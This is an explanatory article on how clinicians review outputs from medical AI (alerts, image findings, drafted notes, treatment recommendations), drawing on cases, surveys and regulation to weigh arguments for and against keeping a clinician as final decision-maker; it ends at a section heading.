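# Clinician review of medical AI outputs: catching the errors a model misses, and who answers for them

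## How clinicians review AI outputs

Clinical AI is software that produces alerts, scores, image readings, draft text or recommendations for use in a patient's care. In most settings, a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other licensed professional) checks the output before it affects the patient, and can accept, change or reject it. This check, called clinician review or keeping a "human in the loop", makes the clinician the final decision-maker in the patient's care. Many laws and professional codes call for it.

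A doctor reviewing AI output starts from a finished proposal instead of writing a reply or reaching a diagnosis from scratch. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality and safety of care, describes this as a move from decision-maker to AI reviewer, with the clinician as the last filter. The arrangement assumes that people review well and consistently, which in the agency's view they do not always do. Supporters and critics of clinician review disagree mainly about how far that assumption fails.

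### What clinicians review

Most outputs are one of four kinds. A risk alert warns about what may happen to a patient. For example, a program tracks the pulse, temperature and laboratory results of everyone on a ward and displays a warning when a patient's values resemble early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An image finding marks something on a scan, such as a shadow on a chest radiograph that may be lung cancer, for a radiologist to confirm or dismiss.

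The third kind of output is drafted text, such as replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website, and visit notes that "ambient" software writes from the conversation in the consulting room. Most newer tools of this sort run on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents. The fourth kind is a treatment recommendation, which names a drug, a dose or a next step. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a tutorial in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, uses choosing an antibiotic for pneumonia as its running example.

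The evidence a reviewer can use to check an output depends on the type of output. A radiologist can examine the same image as the software, and a doctor can compare a drafted reply with the patient's file. To check an ambient note, the doctor relies mainly on their own memory of the visit. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who leave their notes to software may remember less about the patient, because people retain information better when they have produced it themselves. They would then be checking the note against a weaker memory. A risk alert is hard to check on the spot because it concerns the future. A patient with a high sepsis score may look well because the score is wrong or because symptoms have not yet appeared.

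AI systems also differ in how much of their reasoning a reviewer can see. Older systems follow written rules, for instance that a patient over 65 with kidney problems should get antibiotic X, and a doctor can read the rule and judge whether it fits the patient. Systems that find their own patterns in scans, notes and laboratory values usually don't show the reasons for their outputs. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* also describes agents, AI systems that work through a task in several steps. In its example, an agent looks up the pneumonia guideline, checks the patient's kidney function and drug list, consults a drug-interaction checker and then recommends a dose. A reviewer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether the agent relied on an outdated kidney test.

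### The steps of a review

The same tutorial shows what a full review involves through a hypothetical patient with pneumonia and a recorded mild penicillin allergy. According to the tutorial, the guideline would point to levofloxacin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. An LLM may misread the word "mild", or the low risk of a cross-reaction, and suggest azithromycin with a cephalosporin, which is related to penicillin.

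Review begins when the AI's suggestion appears on the clinician's screen, often inside the electronic health record, the digital file of the patient's diagnoses, drugs, allergies, results and notes. The clinician checks the suggestion against the allergy entry, kidney function and other drugs in the record, and against what the patient says. The patient can add what the record lacks, especially what happened the last time they took penicillin. An allergy recorded as "mild" may have been a childhood rash, or a reaction that nobody described properly.

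The clinician then accepts the suggestion, changes it (for example, by adjusting the dose or replacing one drug in the pair), or rejects it and orders levofloxacin. Changes and rejections both count as overrides. Finally, the software logs the decision with the clinician's name, the time and, in some systems, a reason.

Clinicians may review an output much less thoroughly when it arrives already filled in. The drafted reply is in the message box, the note is in the chart, or the order already has a dose, and the clinician needs only a click to sign. The software still displays the output and logs the result, but the clinician can skip comparing the output with the record and the patient, which is the only step that can reveal an error. Rejecting the draft also takes effort, since the clinician must then write a new one.

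Hospitals bring in AI tools to reduce workload, and AHRQ warns that clinicians may review outputs less carefully to get that benefit. The agency does not estimate how often this happens. Ordinary hospital data would be a poor guide, because a log that holds only a signature and a time looks the same whether the clinician studied the draft or never read it. Researchers get a better measure by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find.

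### Advising, drafting and acting

"Human in the loop" covers three roles, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the clinician does nothing.

A doctor who uses AI advice forms her own judgement and treats the output as one more piece of evidence, much like a colleague's opinion. If she ignores it, care continues as it would have without the software. A doctor who approves an AI draft can also reject it, since nothing goes out unsigned, but the software has already chosen the content and wording. When a doctor supervises a system that acts unless stopped, the action goes ahead if he does nothing.

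The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body of US doctors, draws similar lines for the codes that doctors use to bill for their services. In the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, software is assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Augmentative software, as the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* explains, analyses or quantifies data in a clinically meaningful way, and a physician or other qualified professional still has to interpret the result. Autonomous software draws conclusions of its own, and the taxonomy divides it into three levels:

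- At Level I the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and nothing happens until a clinician acts on them.
- At Level II it initiates the diagnosis or treatment, and alerts the clinician to the chance to override.
- At Level III it initiates treatment, and the clinician must take the initiative to contest it.

Suppose a program examines a photograph of a patient's retina and finds signs of disease. At Level I, it would propose a referral to an eye clinic, and a doctor would have to make it. At Level II, it would start the referral and notify the doctor, who could cancel it. At Level III, the referral would go ahead, and a doctor would have to notice it before objecting. Clinicians supervise the program at both Levels II and III, but only Level II guarantees that they are notified.

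Approving a draft is harder to place on this scale. It formally resembles Level I, because a clinician must act before anything reaches the patient. Where signing has become routine, it works more like Level II, because the text goes out unless someone objects. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel, which maintains the billing codes, revised the taxonomy partly because physicians also wanted more guidance on when they had to interpret an output and when it could stand independently. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that a human is in the loop, but the amount of checking it asks of that person can vary widely.

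### The four possible results

Whatever the role, there are four possible results, because an output is either right or wrong for the patient and the clinician either accepts or overrides it.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrong override |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error | Catch |

In the pneumonia case, ordering the unsuitable cephalosporin would be a missed error, and switching to levofloxacin would be a catch. If the software had suggested levofloxacin and the doctor had replaced it with the cephalosporin, that would have been a wrong override.

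A doctor who rejects a wrong drug and picks another wrong one has overridden the output without catching the error, because catching an error requires correcting it. If two treatments are equally good, replacing one with the other does no harm. When sepsis software fails to flag a patient who has sepsis, the missing alert is also a wrong output, and a clinician who is reassured by it has missed the error despite having had nothing to review.

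A hospital's log records whether a clinician accepted or overrode each output, but not whether the output was correct. That has to be established from the patient's later course or an expert's second look. The share of outputs that clinicians override therefore reveals little on its own about the quality of their review. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. A doctor who signs everything unread lets all 20 errors through. A more sceptical colleague overrides 40 recommendations, 15 correctly and 25 wrongly. She misses only 5 of the software's errors but adds 25 of her own, so 30 patients receive a wrong decision instead of 20. Her review may still be worth having if the errors she caught were dangerous and the ones she introduced were trivial. An evaluation of clinician review therefore has to count both missed errors and wrong overrides, and weigh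 how serious they are.

Missed errors have several causes, and researchers have paid most attention to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The bias can lead a clinician to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because no alert appeared. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) report that most studies find clinicians perform better overall with decision-support software, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. AHRQ notes that automation bias is strongest under time pressure and heavy workload. It also lists a related problem, automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially one that is usually right.

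Automation bias describes how someone checks, while the table describes how the decision turned out. A doctor who signs an accurate draft without reading it has shown automation bias but done no harm. Another doctor may read the whole record carefully and still miss an allergy that nobody wrote down, which is a missed error without automation bias.

### How many clinicians use AI

The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran from mid-January to early February 2026, found that 72% of US physicians used AI for at least one task in their practice, based on 1,342 responses to that question. The share was 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023, though part of the latest rise may reflect a longer questionnaire, since the AMA extended its list of possible uses from 15 to 17. The most quoted figure, 81%, also includes the 9% of physicians who were unsure which AI tools their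 practice offered, so 72% is the better estimate of actual use. The survey report labels the 81% "any awareness or use", but the AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gave it as the share of physicians who use AI in their practices.

Other surveys give lower numbers. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members and found that 63% used AI in January 2026, up from 47% the previous April, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026 and found that 49% used an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, and in the United States only 19% did. Many clinicians evidently use tools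 they say they do not fully trust, though clinicians who express doubts in a survey may not check outputs carefully on a busy ward.

The AMA figures also show which AI outputs doctors see most often: summaries of research and standards of care (39% of physicians); discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%); billing and visit documentation (28%); and summaries of patients' charts (28%). Draft replies to patients' messages reach 19%, about double the 2024 share, and help with diagnosis reaches 17%. AI thus gives doctors text to read and approve far more often than a proposed diagnosis. Yet 27% of the physicians had received no AI training from any source.

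Hospitals increasingly build these tools into their record systems. In 2024, 31.5% of the US hospitals in a national survey had built in generative AI, the kind that produces text, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Many clinicians also consult AI on their own initiative. The largest study of this practice, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026, covered 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly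 about treatment, and clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. This use nominally fits the first of the three roles, a professional deciding with AI advice. But clinicians who ask about an unfamiliar field know less that would help them spot a wrong answer, and if the platform is separate from the patient's record, the hospital has no log of whether they followed the advice.

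## The case for leaving the final decision to a clinician

Supporters of clinician review point out that software works only from the data it receives, while a clinician can also examine the patient, ask questions and notice things nobody has written down. When an output does not fit the patient, they therefore want the clinician to decide. They argue mostly from individual cases, including one from an emergency department in Nevada that several publications have retold.

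### A sepsis alert in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the fullest account. Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. This was the hospital's protocol for a sepsis alert, since early treatment saves lives and extra fluid helps raise blood pressure.

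Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a tube used when a patient's kidneys are failing and a machine has to clean their blood. These patients cannot clear extra fluid normally, so a large volume can end up in the lungs. Hart explained this to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes the change spared the woman a potentially life-threatening complication.

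The story relies on Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson told the magazine that they could not comment on a specific case, but said the hospital uses AI to support its care teams' judgement. In an earlier Associated Press report, which ran in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the woman received a slow infusion of fluids after the physician intervened, and there is no mention of dopamine. Doctors can give both, so the two versions may be compatible. They agree on the alert, the dialysis, the charge nurse's insistence and the physician's intervention.

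Later retellings add no evidence. *Incident 1374* (2026), in the public AI Incident Database, relies on the magazine article alone. It lists the alert's developer as unknown and uses the article's publication date because nobody has given the date of the event. Halamka and Cerrato quote the same article at length in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* and appear to credit Hart with a remark about the five senses that another nurse, Elven Mitchell, made to the magazine.

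Neither version reports whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been right, and the danger may have come from giving the usual fluids to someone whose kidneys could not remove them. The error would then be contextual, meaning that the output was sound as general medicine but wrong for this patient or this place of care. Such errors are the strongest reason to keep a clinician in charge, because better prediction alone does not remove them. Even with a more accurate sepsis model, the next dialysis patient it correctly flagged would still face an order for fluids unless someone also rewrote the protocol.

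### The BioButton pilot

The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously measures heart rate, temperature and breathing. UC Davis Health in California introduced it in 2023 for patients having bone marrow transplants. In the launch announcement, its maker, BioIntelliSense (2023), promised clinicians "unprecedented health status insights" into these vulnerable patients. The company's chief executive, James Mault, later claimed in Fortune (2024) that staff could now see when a patient was about to crash and intervene in time.

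Melissa Beebe, a nurse with 17 years at UC Davis Health and a union representative there, told Scientific American that the sensor's alerts flagged a change in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed up on alarms and found no problem. Hospital leaders had told the nurses that the sensor could help detect haemorrhagic stroke, or bleeding in the brain, early. Beebe objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. The early signs are difficulty waking, slurred speech and poor balance, which the sensor doesn't measure.

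UC Davis Health dropped the BioButton sensor after about a year. According to Beebe, the pilot showed that with the sickest patients "the nurses were catching it much faster". The hospital, which had run the sensor alongside its existing monitors, said only that the new alerts offered no clear advantage over those monitors. Neither gave figures. The pilot is fair evidence that the sensor added little on a ward with experienced nurses and ordinary monitors. We can't infer much from it about software that measures more, and other hospitals have put the same sensor into routine use.

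Concern, a warning system built by a team at Columbia University, provides better support for the idea that nurses notice trouble early. It scores patients by how often and in what way nurses check on them. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the researchers found a strong correlation between a patient's deterioration and increased nurse activity with notes such as "seems off". In initial results, the system gave warning 5 to 26 hours before traditional methods. Nurses evidently respond to something that standard monitoring picks up later, though software can use their response too once it is in the record.

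### Allergies in tests and in real care

There seems to be no well-documented case from real care in which a clinician stopped a drug after noticing an allergy that an AI system had ignored. Such a case would be a clearer example than the Hart case, because an allergy is a simple fact, every record system has a place for it, and ignoring it can be fatal. Pharmacists' logs and hospitals' internal incident reports may well include such cases, but hospitals publish few of them.

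The closest evidence about AI and allergies comes from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, software that listens to a visit and writes the note. Other AI models then looked for errors in the 565 notes and challenged each suspected one. Errors in allergy and medication details were the largest group, at 111 of the 618 confirmed findings, though some findings describe the same error twice. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note contained a prescription and no allergy status. In another, about chest pain, the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording, yet the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of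 21 findings in a random sample, so the errors look real. But no real patient took part and no clinician signed the notes for use in care, so the study has no examples of clinicians catching these errors in practice.

Physicians reviewing AI drafts in real care have caught other kinds of error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in which physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They found 19 with an error that risked serious harm if left in the note. One draft recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. None of the published examples involves an allergy. The physicians were also answering a survey that asked them to look for errors, so they probably read more closely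 than usual.

Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a similar example. A patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, and the decision at the visit was to stop it. The AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," which would look ordinary to anyone who had not been in the room.

Two reports from British healthcare, neither about AI, show that clinicians can catch a mistake in an allergy record but can also overlook a correct entry. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* deals with patients whose records listed an allergy to penicillamine, a different drug, when they were really allergic to penicillin. As a result, one patient received a prescription for a penicillin antibiotic. In the other relevant incidents, healthcare staff spotted the problem before it became clinically significant.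 The Royal College of Pathologists' *First do no harm* describes a patient in intensive care with sepsis and severe pneumonia. Staff gave the patient piperacillin-tazobactam, which contains a penicillin, although the medical record documented a penicillin allergy. The patient had anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, and survived.

An invented case shows how a doctor could catch an AI model's error. A woman comes to a clinic with a dog bite on her hand. An LLM in the record system proposes amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, a penicillin that doctors commonly use for bites. Her allergy field is empty because her only reaction happened twenty years ago in another country. Before signing, the doctor asks whether she has ever reacted badly to a medicine. She says her throat swelled after a penicillin injection and she needed adrenaline. The doctor rejects the proposal, which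 could have killed her, and prescribes doxycycline with metronidazole, neither of which is a penicillin.

### The argument in four premises

The real cases and the invented one share a structure, which supporters can state as four premises:

1. The system lacks or ignores a fact that decides the right treatment.
2. The clinician can obtain that fact.
3. The clinician will notice that the fact conflicts with the output.
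4. The clinician has the authority to stop the action.

When all four conditions hold, clinician review prevents harm the software would have caused on its own. The Hart case met all four, some by a wider margin than others.

The woman's dialysis was the decisive fact in Henderson, but it had no effect on the instruction Hart received. She had only just arrived, so the alert system may have had no data on her kidneys, or it may have had the data but followed a protocol that made no exception for dialysis. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies medical algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out how patients walk or answer questions. This is a general reason to expect such gaps. Hospitals can narrow them by giving the software more data, and sometimes the clinician lacks the relevant fact. A physician at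 Stanford reported that ChatEHR, a tool for asking questions about a patient's record, had found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a definitive diagnosis.

Hart could get the missing fact by examining his patient, and the doctor in the dog-bite example got one by asking a question. A clinician at the bedside usually has this advantage, though nobody could have asked the woman with the dog bite about penicillin if she had arrived unconscious and alone. A pharmacist who checks orders on a screen has much the same record as the software, and has to call the ward to learn more.

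Noticing the conflict takes knowledge and attention as well as access. Hart saw the catheter and understood what it meant for a patient about to receive fluids. He told the charge nurse about it, but she still put the alert first. In the intensive care case, the allergy was already in the record and the patient got penicillin anyway. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Lansing, Michigan, has observed that newer nurses often trust an algorithm over their own observations, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Frequent false alarms make attention harder to sustain. Mitchell, who works in intensive care at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk.

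The premise that the clinician has the authority to change a treatment nearly failed in Henderson. Hart noticed the danger and could refuse to start the fluids himself, but he could not order a different treatment, and the charge nurse could have given the task to someone else. The woman's treatment changed only because a physician, who had the power to change it, happened to be within earshot. Leaving the final decision to a clinician therefore settles little until a hospital has decided which clinician it means and how a nurse who sees a problem can reach that person quickly.

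Beebe's experience with a different alert shows what can happen when no physician steps in. A sepsis alert flagged one of her patients, who had leukaemia. She was sure the algorithm had failed to allow for the disease, but she understood the hospital's rules to require a blood test. Overriding the alert would have needed a physician's approval, and she believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, which exposed the patient to a risk of infection, and the test was negative. The test may still have been justified, since doctors test for sepsis when they cannot rule it out. UC Davis disputed her reading of the rules. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospital said that it recommends the sepsis protocol but does not require it, and that nurses do not face discipline for an override unless it blatantly breaches standards of care. Even so, an experienced nurse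 believed she lacked the authority to override the alert, and staff can use that authority to stop a treatment only if they know they have it.

A survey by National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, suggests that she is not alone. Of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Within that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they were not allowed to override it. The union campaigns against these systems, and its respondents may not represent nurses in general. Their answers also reflect what they believed they were allowed to do, which in Beebe's case differed from what her employer said.

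A clinician can stop a contextual error only by obtaining the fact the software lacked, noticing that it conflicts with the output, and having the authority to act. Suppose, as an illustration, that software makes 100 such errors and that each condition is met in 80% of the cases that met the one before. Clinicians will then stop about 51 errors and miss the other 49. Supporters can accept this result, because preventing 51 errors may be very valuable. They can also use the conditions to decide what changes to press for, since a hospital that wants the benefit has to give its staff access to the patient, time to think and permission to reject the output.

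### What a single case can prove

If Hart's account is accurate, a nurse noticed a fact that an alert and a protocol had left out, and the patient's treatment changed because of it. That one case is enough to show that clinician review is not always an empty formality. A well-told case also shows how a safeguard works and where it is fragile, which a percentage cannot do. A table of overrides, for example, would not show the role of the overhearing physician.

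A single case cannot show how often clinicians catch a model's errors, or how that compares with how often they miss errors or wrongly override the model. Hart does not report how many other dialysis patients the same alert flagged, or how many of their nurses simply started the fluids.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 consultations at 16 clinics in Kenya where staff could ask an LLM for advice. In one case they describe in detail, the LLM made a potentially unsafe recommendation, and the clinician overrode it, reached the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. Taken alone, that case supports leaving the final decision to a clinician. Across the whole sample, however, the panel found 115 responses with potentially harmful advice, and clinicians adopted that advice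 fully or partly in 67 of them. The clinicians had full authority over their decisions, so the fourth premise held throughout, but that was not enough to keep them from following potentially harmful advice.

Some of the 48 may not be catches. Clinicians made no changes in response to the LLM in 62% of the consultations, so some may have avoided harmful advice by ignoring advice in general. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed, and the panel's verdicts depended partly on judgement. Still, 48 out of 115 is a far worse record than a reader would expect from the successful override alone.

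Cases of successful refusal also leave out mistaken refusals, which few clinicians are likely to describe to a journalist. In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, experts examined 1,000 LLM outputs behind red alerts, which warned that something in a clinician's documentation looked wrong or harmful. They rated 918 of the outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but considered the clinicians' own decisions justified in only 284 of the encounters.

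Errors that clinicians catch are more likely to be reported than errors they miss, which distorts any collection of cases. When a clinician catches an error, at least one person knows what the software proposed and why it was wrong. The patient is usually safe, so the clinician can describe the case without admitting fault. When a clinician misses an error, nobody may realise it happened. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had developed trouble breathing, her doctors could have blamed her kidneys or the sepsis, and might never have considered the alert. A clinician who recognises such a mistake has professional and legal reasons to keep quiet about it.

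Some errors that a reviewer misses are found only because someone else happens to notice them later. *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?*, an essay that retells a case from London, describes a healthy man in his twenties who received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening. An AI-written summary in his record listed invented diagnoses and treatment, namely type 2 diabetes and several medicines. A staff member had noticed problems in the draft but was distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. A nurse questioned the entry the day after the letter arrived, when the man came in for a routine blood test. Supporters of clinician review can cite the nurse's question and critics the failed first check, both of which became public because of the mistaken letter. In other cases the patient may be the last check. The Next Web's *AI scribes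 are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports on errors collected by a watchdog. In one, a note recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Routine catches are missing from the public record too. A pharmacist who changes a dose leaves an entry in a log, but few reporters would write about it. Published cases therefore probably include too many dramatic rescues and too few routine corrections and unnoticed failures. Nobody can tell from the cases alone which of these distortions is larger.

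### Who holds the view, and which rules adopt it

Doctors' and nurses' organisations are the most prominent supporters of leaving the final decision to a clinician. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. It opposes using AI in place of a physician's review when a health insurer decides whether to cover treatment. It also calls for standards on evidence and explanation, so that physicians can understand and evaluate a tool's recommendations. The policies commit the AMA to lobby for such rules but do not bind hospitals.

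In a separate statement with the Digital Medicine Society, the AMA listed five enduring responsibilities of physicians. Medical Economics' *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (2026) notes that the statement followed a *JAMA* essay with the opposite message, that AI might be ready to outperform physicians at tasks such as diagnosing conditions and recommending treatments.

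Nurses put more weight on the power to refuse automated advice. Euronews reports that National Nurses United has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at US hospitals and wants nurses who disregard such advice to be protected from discipline. The University of Minnesota's *AI needs a nurse* summarises the work of a 12-member expert panel that examined AI against the American nurses' code of ethics and called for active oversight by nurses. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, goes further than most hospital leaders. He told Scientific American that when a doctor and a nurse disagree about an AI tool, people should "believe the nurse".

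Some hospitals have made this principle a rule. According to Halamka and Cerrato, an executive-led process at the Mayo Clinic must approve every clinical AI application before staff use it. Complex tools that could affect urgent or critical decisions need "proactive human review", with qualified clinical users making the decision. This would appear to require a clinician's decision before a sepsis alert could trigger treatment. Specialists have proposed similar limits for particular tasks. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a review of ways to remove mistaken allergy labels, recommends that a clinician explicitly sign off any LLM summary before it can alter an allergy entry.

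In its 2021 guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, the World Health Organization said that humans should stay in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. This is part of the first of its six principles, protecting autonomy. The guidance is advice to governments and developers and has no legal force.

US law uses clinician review to decide which software needs regulating. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software falls outside the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies this test in guidance revised in January 2026. The test concerns the second and third premises, since a doctor who can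 see the reasons for a recommendation has a better chance of noticing what it leaves out. It does not give anyone the authority to stop a treatment, and a doctor who can review the reasons might not do so.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering authority as well. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital would struggle to meet that duty if it left a nurse to supervise an alert she had no power to reject.

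These requirements do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, a European nurse in Hart's position has to rely on national law and the hospital's own rules for the right to refuse.

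## The case against relying on clinician review

Some doctors and researchers think a clinician's approval protects patients poorly and leaves developers with too little responsibility. Others think software should handle certain routine tasks without anyone approving each case, because approval takes time and money and may introduce new errors. Since January 2026, Utah has been testing a chatbot that could eventually renew prescriptions without case-by-case approval, though a physician has had to approve all of its early renewals.

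### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), starts with an ordinary consultation. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule she judges to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the clinician accepts the output, the patient may undergo a biopsy and other unnecessary care that could harm them. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient's cancer will have gone untreated for longer, and she may be liable for the delay.

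This example is harder for supporters of review than Hart's refusal to give fluids. The endocrinologist has examined the patient and noticed the conflict, and she has the authority to reject the output, but she has no good way to tell whether she or the tool is right. Even if she trusts her own reading, she has a reason to go along with the software, because an unnecessary biopsy would look like caution in the patient's file, while a cancer missed after a warning would look like negligence.

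The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization support clinician review. The approach comes from engineering, and it appeals to regulators and developers because it seems to offer safety while letting new systems reach patients quickly. But it requires clinicians who already work at the limits of their time and attention to oversee algorithms whose reasoning they cannot see, and to interpret each output in light of the patient's illness, culture and values. It therefore assumes that the same person can care for patients and reliably correct the errors of complex software, an assumption that Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider fragile. They conclude that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe for patients.

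"Healthcare AI" covers products with very different regulation. Image-reading software in radiology counts as a medical device, so a regulator oversees it. Hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and primary care doctors often use general-purpose LLMs, and both are frequently unregulated. A radiologist's review may therefore add a second safeguard, while a family doctor's review of a chatbot's output may be the only safeguard.

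Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors similarly argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that AI meant to assist doctors risks placing an "almost superhuman" burden on them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

### Attention fades as software improves

Before the BMJ article, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued in *JAMA* that human vigilance is an unreliable way to keep AI safe because people are prone to err. Rather than abandon review, their paper, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, suggested ways to design it that would help clinicians stay alert. The BMJ article adds that a rule relying on vigilance is unfair if everyone knows that vigilance fails, because it makes doctors answer for failures that other people could have foreseen.

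AHRQ describes several ways vigilance fails, including the vigilance decrement, a gradual loss of alertness in people who watch for something that rarely happens. Suppose a doctor reviews 40 model-drafted replies a day and one in 200 is wrong. She will see about one error in a five-day week, with no sign of which draft contains it. A plausible suggestion can also narrow a clinician's thinking. A doctor who sees pneumonia suggested on her screen may not consider a blood clot in the lung. If she already suspected pneumonia, she may check the suggestion less closely because it matches her own view.

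Because of the vigilance decrement, review may become less useful as models improve, even while patients become safer. In another invented example, a better model cuts errors from 20 to 10 in every 1,000 outputs, and the share that the doctor catches falls from 50% to 30%. Seven errors now reach patients instead of ten. The improvement comes entirely from the model, since the doctor used to stop ten errors and now stops three. A hospital that saw harm falling could easily credit the doctor's review.

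In the 2026 Lancet article *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, which they call "symbolic reassurance". This can do harm if a hospital or regulator, trusting clinicians to catch errors, requires less testing of the software beforehand.

### Supporters' reply: give reviewers what they need

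Many supporters of clinician review agree that a clinician's presence is not enough. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, who name four conditions for effective review. The clinician needs to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice. Their framework applies these conditions from the system's purchase until its retirement, so both the hospital and the person who signs have duties.

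If the endocrinologist knew how often the tool's "highly suspicious" flags on thyroid nodules turned out to be cancer in patients like hers, she could weigh the warning against her own reading. Knowing this would not remove her fear of a lawsuit, which depends on the law.

Time is the hardest condition to meet, since careful review uses up some of the time the tools save. The legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed care, most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little room for the oversight that current rules expect, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give reviewers clear, limited roles, with training and continuing monitoring.

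This brings supporters and critics fairly close on what a well-run hospital should do, but they still disagree about what to do where the conditions are missing. A supporter would probably still prefer a tired reviewer to none, since the reviewer would stop some errors. The BMJ critics can answer that the reviewer also takes the blame for the errors that get through. Price's long-term proposal avoids the problem by having regulators evaluate AI systems as independent tools that could work without constant supervision where medical resources are limited.

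### The argument for acting without approval

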